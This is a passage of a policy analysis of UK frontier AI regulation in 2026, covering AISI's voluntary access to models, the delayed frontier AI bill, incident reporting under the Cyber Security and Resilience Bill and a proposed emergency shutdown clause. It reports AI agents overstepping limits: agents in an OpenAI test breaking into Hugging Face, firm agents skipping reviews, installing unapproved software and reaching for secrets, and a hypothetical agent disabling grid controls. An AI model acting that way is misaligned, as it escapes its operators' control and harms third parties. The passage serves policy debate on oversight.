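In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI's record since 2024 suggests that access is the least neglected of the three, since developers usually grant it. AISI has no public means of settling a disagreement.

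In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's work to that of Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He argued that laws need expert institutions to support them. However, AISI still needs developers' agreement to access their models, whereas the factory inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent.

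### Whether a legal right would have helped

If Parliament had already given AISI a right to test frontier models before release, the effect of that right in September would have depended on why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

If the decision was purely commercial, a right backed by fines would probably have worked, since Anthropic has British customers it would not want to lose. But the right would have had to cover models not on the British market, because Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to organisations in Britain.

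If Anthropic was following a White House request, a duty under British law would have given it a lawful reason to object, or to propose that both governments test at the same time. It might have complied with the White House anyway, because a company that needs the US government's goodwill to launch its next product can't treat a request as entirely optional.

A British legal right to access models would have been almost useless against an order like the one in June. That order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so it would have barred British testers in AISI's San Francisco office as well as in London. Anthropic would have had to break either American or British law, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American government, which could shut it down. Britain could then have fined the company or restricted its products, with some harm to British users, but it still would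 not have had the model. Opponents of compulsion add that even the threat of it could make developers less willing to share.

European experience offers limited guidance. The EU has legal powers over general-purpose models, but its cyber security agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could begin testing Mythos 5 in September, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its experience did not test the Act's powers. It does suggest that a strong regulator does not by itself secure access for other public bodies in the same jurisdiction.

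A more modest duty to disclose information might have been more useful in September than a right to test. Parliament could require a developer to tell AISI when it has a model above a certain level of capability, to say whether a foreign government has restricted access to it, and to share its own safety results. American export rules might prevent the developer from sharing some technical details. But ministers would at least have learned from Anthropic, before the launch, that a stronger model existed and that AISI would not be testing it.

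## The frontier AI bill promised in 2024, and the case for waiting

A duty on developers to tell AISI about new models would have fitted easily into the bill Labour promised in 2024. That February Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said a Labour government would bring in a statutory code and legally require AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour also wanted them to report any plan to train a model beyond certain capabilities, and to test models under independent oversight.

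### What Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", Computer Weekly reported. The promise did not cover the many thousands of businesses that only use AI, so it was much narrower than the EU's AI Act.

The King's Speech two weeks after the election was more cautious. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names bills for employment rights and English devolution but none for AI. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a full AI bill. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke found only two mentions of AI in the briefing notes, and inferred that the legislation was unfinished or that ministers wanted to consult again.

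Ministers gave more detail over the next seven months. According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), a main aim of the bill was to make companies keep their promise to submit frontier models for government testing before release. In January 2025 the government also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing. A written statement of 3 February (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025) described "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the voluntary commitments AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

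The Seoul commitments go further than the Bletchley pledges on testing. Companies agreed to publish the level of risk they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. A law based on the Seoul commitments could therefore require a company to stop developing or deploying a model, while one based on the Bletchley pledges would give testers access to it. Without a draft bill, nobody outside government could tell which kind of law ministers had in mind.

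### Two years of delay

In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. On 10 January 2025 the government replied to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had examined AI policy. The committee published the reply as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the Society for Computers and Law, ministers agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said they would consult on it shortly.

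In February, unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Jackson noted that in the same month the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Chi Onwurah said the science committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk was the reason the bill had not appeared. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and on timing.

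By December 2025 supporters within Labour were blaming "competing priorities" for the delay, as in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The promise may also have grown, since Mondaq reported that peers were frustrated by the absence of "comprehensive AI legislation" promised under Keir Starmer, which sounds much larger than the targeted bill of February 2025. A larger bill takes longer to draft and attracts more opposition. Ministers had just seen this happen with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, whose final stages became a long dispute between the two Houses over AI and copyright.

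The government then raised hopes of a consultation in late 2025, but none had appeared by March 2026, according to the Conservative peer Lord Holmes in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. Holmes noted that ministers had said they needed new Acts for frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules. He expected the next King's Speech to contain no AI bill, and the session that opened that May has not produced one.

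Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had meanwhile promised Onwurah's committee legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation. This promise was weaker than the manifesto's because it depended on someone first finding a gap. In February 2026 Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan whether the government had done the gap analysis that MPs had requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen a single review of that kind, according to a transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Officials looked for gaps one harm at a time, and his only example was online safety.

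Andy Burnham now hopes to reach an AI agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He accepts that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit that November, The Straits Times reported, but he has not promised a British bill in the meantime.

### Too early or too late

In the same evidence session, Narayan argued for waiting. He thinks AI is more like the internet than a new medicine, which needs approval before anyone can sell it. In his view, regulators should enforce existing law once a system is in use, while AISI works with developers to reduce risks beforehand. He warned that "static forms of regulation" might not suit future developments.

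David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course fairly cheaply but doesn't know which harms the technology will cause. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and public services have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can notice quickly and undo at low cost.

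Ministers have learned more about how AI agents get out of tests by waiting. In 2023 they could only guess, and they now have detailed accounts of several cases. But knowledge about AI goes out of date. AISI's hardest hacking tasks stopped distinguishing between the best models within about a year of a model first solving one, so officials know less about the next model than three years of study would suggest.

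Britain's leverage over AI developers is also falling, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, the civil service is adopting AI widely, and the US government increasingly treats its companies' models as a strategic asset. Britain never had much leverage over American developers, which weakens the case for hurrying to use it but is also a reason not to let it shrink further.

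### Rules that date

The first Act to cover frontier AI would almost certainly contain mistakes. For example, if Parliament had defined powerful models by their training compute in early 2024, the definition would have started to go out of date within months, when developers began releasing models that reason at length.

The EU chose such a measure in its AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. But the European Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can also designate models that fall below it. A British Act could include the same powers.

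Narayan's own example supports this method. Officials found that some AI chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act because they don't connect users with each other or search the live internet. Before knowing exactly which chatbots would cause harm, ministers asked Parliament for a power, in the Crime and Policing Bill, to bring chatbots within the Act later.

A broad power over AI would let ministers decide important questions with little scrutiny and leave companies unsure what rules to expect. Parliament could limit the power to developers above a certain size, require ministers to consult AISI before using it, and make it expire after a few years unless both Houses renew it.

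Parliament's slowness is also a weaker reason for delay than it seems. The government published its online harms white paper in April 2019, the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, and the first duties on illegal content became enforceable in March 2025, nearly six years after the white paper. A frontier AI bill aimed at a few companies might take two years. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold over those two years. If ministers start only when the danger is obvious, their rules will take effect several generations of models too late.

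### Investment

Britain is a small market compared with the United States or the EU, and a company that dislikes British rules can expand elsewhere. Jackson cited a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost the country more than £150 billion. Jackson also warned that stricter rules might deter Google and Meta from growing in Britain.

The Microsoft figure is a poor guide to the promised bill's effects. It comes from a company that sells AI, and it covers the cost of slow adoption across the whole economy, whereas the bill would have placed duties on a handful of developers. Hospitals and accountancy firms could have kept buying AI products much as before, unless a developer withheld or delayed one.

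Holmes argues that good regulation attracts investment, citing the "regulatory sandbox" for financial technology, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. Nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied it. But a sandbox mostly helps firms, so its popularity is weak evidence of how developers would react to compulsory testing. A better argument is that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. The Society for Computers and Law reported that the Commons business committee made this case in November, alongside a calculation that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The size of the effect is uncertain, and nobody seems to have measured how much a frontier AI law would increase trust.

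The more serious risk is that developers would withhold their best models from Britain. Whether they would depends less on the cost of the duties than on how the US government would respond.

### What sector regulators can do

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. These regulators know their own fields. A medical regulator, for example, understands how doctors use a diagnostic tool, and a new AI regulator would take years to learn as much. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a single body for every sector could end up applying the same rules to very different uses. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that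 the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

This is a good argument against a single regulator for all AI, but it has little bearing on the 2024 promise. Radmore noted in *Government responds on governance of AI* that Labour intended to leave the uses of AI to the sector regulators. Labour intended to legislate only for the few organisations that develop frontier systems, and no sector regulator specialises in those organisations. When a peer asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system because of risks found before its release, his best example was a set of legal conditions on automated decisions about people.

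However, the ICO, the media regulator Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the committee in February 2026 that technology was changing faster than they could regulate it. The equality commission's budget has been frozen for more than a decade. Witnesses at that session also said that powers would not help a regulator without money and skilled staff, which partly supports Narayan's view that expertise has to come first.

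### Expertise without power

Britain has had a well-funded expert body, AISI, for three years, and much of what it has achieved happened because developers wanted it to. Persuasion is likely to fail when safety measures would put the company at a disadvantage, such as by delaying a launch when a rival is about to release a similar model. The government has not published enough for outsiders to tell how often developers take AISI's advice, or whether serious disagreements are rare or kept private.

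Narayan's reason for leaving AISI without statutory powers has also weakened. In February 2026 he told the human rights committee that AISI's access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world, and that he saw no need to redesign the institute to improve it. He promised to keep the question under review. His reasoning depended on that access continuing, but seven months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it.

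### Pressure for a bill

Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill on AI in November 2023, when his party was in government. It would create an AI Authority to monitor whether the country's regulation as a whole was working and to apply a set of principles, according to his *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025). His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) renewed the call for a law covering every sector. At the launch, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that "wait and see" inevitably turns into "whack-a-mole", meaning hurried responses to one problem after another.

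Holmes's bill and Labour's promise address different problems. An authority that checks other regulators' performance could find that no regulator is responsible for frontier developers, but it would still need further powers over those developers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, made a broader proposal in September 2026, after taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten sessions of oral evidence. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that powerful developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

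Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee wants an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a new independent body that could order a dangerous system off the market. Providers would need approval before offering a system that poses a high risk to human rights. Parliament would put AISI on a statutory footing, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new models to it for testing. The committee also wants to ban the development of AI powerful enough to evade human control. Its chair, Alex Sobel, has a private member's bill with a similar aim.

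Most of the harms in the committee's summary come from people using AI on other people: prisons profiling inmates, employers disciplining staff on a computer's suggestion, and police or companies scanning faces in public. These harms are strong evidence for better rights to an explanation and redress. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, though the committee also considered the July break-in at Hugging Face. A bill covering both subjects would win more supporters but give ministers more to argue about. If ministers want frontier duties quickly, a short bill like the one described in February 2025 is more likely to achieve that.

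The government had until 14 November to reply. On 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues noted that a full AI Act would take time to draft and could not address the committee's immediate concerns by itself. Both points are correct, and both already applied in July 2024.

Public opinion seems to favour a law, although the evidence is thin. Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89 per cent of respondents supported an independent AI regulator, but he does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. Most people will support an independent regulator for almost anything if no drawbacks are mentioned. A more useful poll would ask whether people would still want the law if it meant getting new AI products some months later than Americans do. Even then, support for a regulator would not settle what powers it should have.

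### When waiting has gone on too long

People who defend waiting should be able to say what would end it, and the Conservative government came close to doing so in February 2024. In its consultation response, it said it would consider binding rules if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it doubted that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It also wanted to be confident that a law would not unduly hold back innovation or competition.

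These conditions included no numbers or dates, and ministers would decide when events had met them. Before the 2024 election, MPs on the science committee recommended that the next government report to Parliament every quarter on its "stated criteria for triggering a decision to legislate" and whether developments had met them, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

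Much of the 2024 test now looks satisfied. AISI's directors see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch, and no British regulator checks how developers contain dangerous tests. Only the condition about innovation is still seriously disputed, and a minister who wanted to delay legislation could dispute it indefinitely.

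Labour ministers have offered a vaguer test. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that they would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. He did not say how anyone would know when that had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already disclosed break-ins by their models, so incidents that serious were evidently not enough to prompt regulation. His promise in October to legislate "wherever necessary" was vague in the same way.

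A better test would use events that ministers can observe before anyone suffers serious harm. For example, a developer might release a model despite an unresolved warning from AISI, or keep an incident from the government for months, as happened in Australia. The same kind of escape might also recur after a company said it had fixed the cause. The case for waiting would be stronger if developers accepted AISI's recommendations, reported incidents within days and kept giving AISI their strongest models, because a law would then add less.

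AISI is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham has asked the companies to work with AISI on the standards. Ministers could set a date by which each leading developer must say whether it will follow them and let someone outside the company check. If even one refused, that would answer the 2024 question of whether every company will carry out voluntary measures.

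## Reporting and investigating AI incidents: the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers never published the frontier AI bill, but in October 2026 they added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. That bill had little to do with AI when the government introduced it in November 2025. It updates the rules that protect hospitals, power networks and other essential services from cyber-attacks and computer failures. Those rules place duties on the organisations that run the services, which limits what an added clause can do about the companies that develop AI.

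### The 2018 rules and the organisations the bill adds

According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services (in transport, energy, water, health and digital infrastructure) and to providers of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Both groups must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems behind their services.

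Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own sector. The government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that the risks include equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. An electricity company therefore already has to guard against a misbehaving AI agent on its own network, even if nobody intends harm.

According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill adds four kinds of organisation: data centres, managed service providers, large load controllers and critical suppliers. A managed service provider runs or looks after other organisations' IT, and its deep access to their systems makes it attractive to attackers. A large load controller can remotely turn electricity demand up or down, for example across a network of car chargers.

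The bill's provisions on critical suppliers matter most for AI. The government illustrated the danger with the cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for the NHS. The attack led to the loss of about 11,000 appointments and cost the public £32.7 million. Under the bill, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if it directly supplies a regulated organisation and a failure of its systems could disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. A company has no duties as a critical supplier until a regulator designates it.

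An AI company could in principle become a critical supplier. In August Lord Ravensdale, an independent peer, proposed barring regulators from designating a company solely because it supplies one operator. His amendment would have reserved designation for suppliers whose failure could spread across the economy. A leading AI developer with customers in many sectors might still qualify, but a small firm selling an agent to a single water company would not.

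### The 24-hour report

At present an operator has up to 72 hours to report a serious incident. The bill would require a first report within 24 hours of the operator becoming aware of the incident and a full report within 72 hours. The operator would send both to the sector's regulator, with copies to the NCSC. The bill as introduced sets a maximum fine of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2 per cent for lesser ones.

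To decide whether it has to report an incident, an operator considers how many users were affected, how long the incident lasted, how large an area it covered and whether data was compromised. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that operators also consider whether a machine-learning system had caused a kind of failure new to their sector, even if somebody had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The bill went to the Lords without this addition.

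A report written within three days will often be wrong about the cause. METR and Redwood's investigators had the transcripts, but they still needed six days at OpenAI to reconstruct what the agents had done at Hugging Face, and they left some questions open. Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers attacked it in 2015, proposed a further report, a month after the full one, on the root cause and the steps taken in response. One of her amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would also have let AISI ask a digital service provider for an interim report. The 24-hour report helps officials to contain an attack, but for AI incidents the report on the root cause would probably be more useful, because officials need to know the cause to prevent another attack.

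### From refusal to a government clause

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the rules cover. She wanted to know whether the existing definition already included generative models and agents. She also wanted the rules to cover small providers if AISI or the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, judged that they posed a risk out of proportion to their size.

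The Lords committee stage began on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Around that time, the minister refused to bring AI developers into the scheme.

There is a reasonable case for the refusal. A cyber security duty requires a company to protect the systems that its own service depends on. A developer could comply by keeping its chatbot running and its customers' data safe, even while an agent in one of its test environments attacked somebody else. Adding developers to the list would have given a regulator some authority over them, but it would not have imposed on them a duty written for the danger that the July incidents exposed.

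Six weeks later, ministers were less sure that the bill should leave out the subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how to strengthen the scheme against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Possible changes included ways to identify and report near misses, and to understand AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

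The statement came with several measures that needed no new law. Ministers extended the work of two pilot schemes, which had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. Officials began to plan how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government also promised to explore verification, meaning technical ways to check a developer's claims about how it built or tested a system.

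Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the reporting plans, telling ITPro that a duty to report might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not on the AI companies.

The government tabled its clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the clause was meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation would follow after consultation with industry.

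### What the clause would do

Press accounts differ widely on the scope of the clause. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make developers test their own models, and punish those who refused. Miller, in the LBC opinion piece *Cyber security*, described a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

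Smith's account leaves out those five words, which limit the clause to investigations after something has gone wrong. A developer would not come under the clause merely by training a very capable model, and AISI could not use it to examine a new model before release. The power also would not apply if an agent misbehaved without causing an incident.

Smith may still be right about how much officials could demand once the power arises. An investigator who can only ask for documents depends on what the company wrote down, and rerunning the model under the same conditions may be the only way to find out why an agent acted as it did. A power to require testing would therefore suit an inquiry into an AI incident. Telecompaper mentions later secondary legislation, so ministers would settle much of the detail after the bill becomes law, and that detail will decide whether the clause is closer to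 Miller's version or Smith's.

Smith relies on the critical supplier rules to argue that a developer could come within the bill, and so receive a demand, if an energy company or data centre uses its model or builds on an open-weight model it released. A regulator would first have to designate the developer, which requires direct supply and a serious risk to the essential service. An energy company's use of a chatbot to draft letters would not meet the second condition. A company that downloads an open-weight model from a public website may have no dealings with the developer, so it is hard to see how the developer supplies it directly.

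Smith mentions sanctions for refusal but does not specify amounts. The bill's ordinary fines are an obvious model, and 4 per cent of worldwide turnover would be a large sum for any of the leading developers.

The clause seems to extend to companies abroad, as Smith says. It would be of little use otherwise, because most frontier developers are American. But a demand sent to a company in California would be hard to enforce, particularly if the American government told the company not to answer.

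Smith's larger worry is that Britain will lose access to the best models because of regulation. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so its figure must have other causes, and it is weak evidence about the effect of a clause that applies only after an incident.

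### Control through the British customer

The government could also deal with a foreign AI product by giving orders to the British organisation using it. The cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, proposed such orders, called "vendor-related directions", in amendments listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*. A minister could issue one if an organisation's use of somebody else's goods or services might endanger national security and the order was necessary and proportionate.

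The order could require a power company to stop using a product, remove it, disable it or change how it works. Under the amendment, it does not matter whether the vendor is established in the United Kingdom. The power company has to obey, so the government does not need the vendor's cooperation or a foreign court's help. Ministers would normally consult the power company and the vendor first, but could skip the consultation and keep the order secret on national security grounds.

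They could also create a scheme requiring organisations to refer certain purchases to the government. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes's warning that companies might have to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. The text of the amendment supports his warning, though both Houses would have to approve the scheme first.

These directions would be more dependable than the AI clause for removing a dangerous agent from a British power station. They would do nothing about the same agent while it was still with its developer, and they would not help officials find out why it had failed.

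### An agent in an electricity company

Suppose an electricity company large enough to fall under the 2018 rules lets an AI agent maintain its software. One Monday, while trying to fix a fault, the agent switches off controls it did not have permission to change, and part of a city loses power. Engineers notice at 9 a.m.

The company would have to make its first report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its full report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It would have to do so whether or not AI was involved, because the loss of power is serious whatever caused it. The AI clause should also apply, because the agent acted outside its instructions and the incident followed. Officials could therefore seek information about what the agent did and why. If a regulator had designated the agent's developer as a critical supplier, the developer would be covered as well.

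If a criminal gang used an agent to break in and turn off the same controls, the company would have the same reporting duty, but the clause as worded would not apply. The agent would have done what the gang wanted, so nobody would have lost control of it. Most of the AI-assisted attacks now reported to the NCSC are probably of this kind.

In the early hours of an incident, the company may not know which of these has happened. Officials might have to show that control had been lost before they could demand the records that would prove it. The regulations could avoid this by letting officials act on reasonable suspicion.

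Miller, whose firm HelmGuard works in cyber security, raises a different problem with the wording: "you can't lose oversight you never had". If the electricity company never monitored its agent, its lawyers could say that it had no oversight to lose. That argument would probably fail, because the clause refers to oversight *or* control. A company that gives an agent instructions and permissions is trying to control it, and an agent that exceeds them has escaped that control even if nobody was monitoring it. A clause that covered an "absence" of oversight would remove the doubt and stop careless companies from having a better defence than careful ones.

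### The Hugging Face break-in

Miller writes that many people see the July attack on Hugging Face as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. The clause would probably not have covered the attack.

The break-in was a loss of control on any ordinary reading, so it meets the trigger, but it is hard to connect to the scheme. The bill protects essential and digital services in the United Kingdom, whereas OpenAI was running an internal test and the victim was a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not a regulated organisation, and no regulator could have designated it as a critical supplier, because that part of the bill was not yet law.

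Had the bill been in force, British officials' legal powers over the incident would not have depended on how dangerous the agents were. Officials might have had powers if Hugging Face counted as a cloud computing provider serving British customers, if a British hospital or data centre relied on the site and suffered disruption when the company shut the intruders out, or if a regulator had already designated OpenAI because a power network used its models. Otherwise, they would have had to ask OpenAI to cooperate, as they do now.

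The Australian government did not learn of the breach of its Medicare portal for about three months. If the same thing happened to an NHS system, the 24-hour rule would not necessarily help, because the 24 hours start when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The developer is far better placed to notice first because it holds the agent's records, but the bill gives developers no general duty to tell anyone. This is the best argument for extending mandatory reporting to them. Such a duty could be narrow, requiring a developer to tell the owner and the NCSC within a day of learning that its agent has entered somebody else's system.

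### Near misses

HelmGuard's own agents changed colleagues' code, skipped compulsory reviews and installed unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from the firm's live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. Miller says these actions were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. None caused an incident, and under the bill a company would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. Miller's firm sells security, but the point about reporting does not depend on whose agents they were.

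The bill treats near misses differently depending on the operator. Its general definition of an incident, as it stood in August, included any event "capable of having" a harmful effect on a system, which would cover many near misses. But most operators have to report only incidents that have had, or are likely to have, a significant impact. Data centres must also report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. So a data centre might have to report that it had stopped an agent just in time, while a power company in the same position would not.

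Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed cutting both of the broader phrases. Her concern is understandable, because large organisations constantly block hostile traffic, and almost any of it could have done harm if the defences had failed. A regulator would learn very little from a report on each blocked attempt.

For AI agents, the duty could be much narrower. An operator might have to report only when its agent went outside its permissions and another safeguard, or luck, prevented serious damage. These events are much rarer than blocked attacks, and other operators can learn from each one what to look for. Civil aviation rules have long required reports of certain dangerous events in which nobody was hurt, and they protect people who report honest mistakes. Without similar protection, an operator has a reason not to monitor its agents too closely, because it can't report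 incidents it hasn't seen.

Voluntary reporting can work when those who report get something useful back, but most reports tend to come from organisations that are already careful. AISI reported its own July incident to the NCSC and the Information Commissioner, but it is a government body whose job is to study such failures. A company selling an agent to a hospital has more to lose by reporting a failure.

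### Powers for AISI and a single cyber regulator

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and professor of engineering at Oxford, wanted to use the bill to give AISI a statutory role. One of his amendments would have required digital service providers that rely on an AI product in the UK to take account of AISI's guidance, as well as the Information Commission's, when managing risks to their systems. Mondaq describes this and two other amendments as linked to statutory powers for AISI. A related proposal was titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

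The guidance amendment is more modest and suits AISI as it is. The Institute knows how agents fail, and the Information Commission has the legal authority to act on that knowledge. Powers of inspection and enforcement would turn AISI into a regulator, which ministers have refused to do since 2023. Such powers would also fit poorly in a bill about essential services, because AISI is mainly interested in models that no essential service has started to use.

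Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, thinks the bill covers too little of the economy and divides responsibility among too many bodies. He proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend new sectors for regulation as threats emerged. Lord Holmes supported him. Birt also wanted the bill to cover companies that create, distribute or support software, so it might have applied to many AI developers without mentioning AI.

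The government rejected the idea of a single regulator. Such a regulator would have a clear advantage if the same agent failed in a hospital, a water company and a cloud provider in one week. Under the bill, three regulators would each receive one report and might each treat it as an isolated fault. The NCSC would receive copies of all three and could spot the pattern, but it is not a regulator and couldn't order anyone to fix the cause. However, a new regulator would lack the existing regulators' knowledge of their sectors, and it would compete with them, AISI and the NCSC for the same few specialists.

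Other peers proposed powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

### Scrutiny

MPs completed their main stages on the bill on 16 June, three weeks before OpenAI began the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they never examined the AI clause in committee. Peers had little time to examine it either. Smith complained on 24 October that the following Monday, a week after the clause appeared, would probably be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House.

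That was too pessimistic, because the Commons debated the bill again in late November. But MPs get much less time to consider changes made by the Lords than a committee gets to examine a bill, and the debate went badly for the government on this point. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her.

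The minister may just have been badly briefed, which would not be a fault in the law, and the electricity company above would have been a good enough answer. It is more troubling if he could not answer because officials had not yet decided the limits of the clause. If the minister proposing a duty can't give an example of it, companies can't prepare for it and MPs can't judge whether the power is too wide.

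Parliament will have another chance to scrutinise the rules when ministers bring forward the regulations, although it can rarely amend them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted at least eight weeks of public consultation before ministers made certain regulations under the bill. He also acted on a recommendation by the Lords committee that examines ministers' law-making powers, and tried to remove a power that would let ministers change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for codes of practice.

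Another of his amendments would have required ministers to report on how the legislation was working at least every three years instead of every five. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, suggested every two years. Five years is a normal interval for reviewing rules about power stations, but it is very long for AI agents, because AISI measures the doubling time of their hacking ability in months.

The government has also limited the countries that can receive information under the scheme to members of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper. These include the home countries of most frontier developers outside China, but not Japan, India or Singapore, which have AI institutes like Britain's and may suffer the same failures.

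### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026, when ITPro called it "upcoming". IBTimes UK reported that, after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers planned one more amendment to require a review of whether the rules should cover government services. The two Houses therefore still had to agree on a final text.

After Royal Assent, ministers would still have to consult industry and write regulations, and Parliament would have to consider them, before the AI clause took full effect. If an AI agent disabled part of the electricity network this winter, the electricity company would report it within 72 hours under the 2018 rules, and officials would have to ask the agent's developer for help.

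## Emergency powers to shut systems down

A developer that agreed to help could probably stop its own agent faster than any minister could. The AI kill switch proposal is for emergencies when asking the developer does not work or nobody knows whom to ask.

### New clause 12

Alex Sobel tabled the proposal as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for debate in the Commons on 16 June 2026. He had worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven MPs backed him: seven from Labour, two Conservatives (including George Freeman, a former science minister), one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

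*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow ministers to write regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed". The clause would not create this power by itself, and a government that disliked the idea could choose not to write the regulations.

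Before giving an order, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that there was a compromise of computer systems within the bill's scope, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". This term means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The clause would apply whether or not the AI had acted by itself so, unlike the government's own clause on AI incidents, it covers criminals using AI as well as loss of control.

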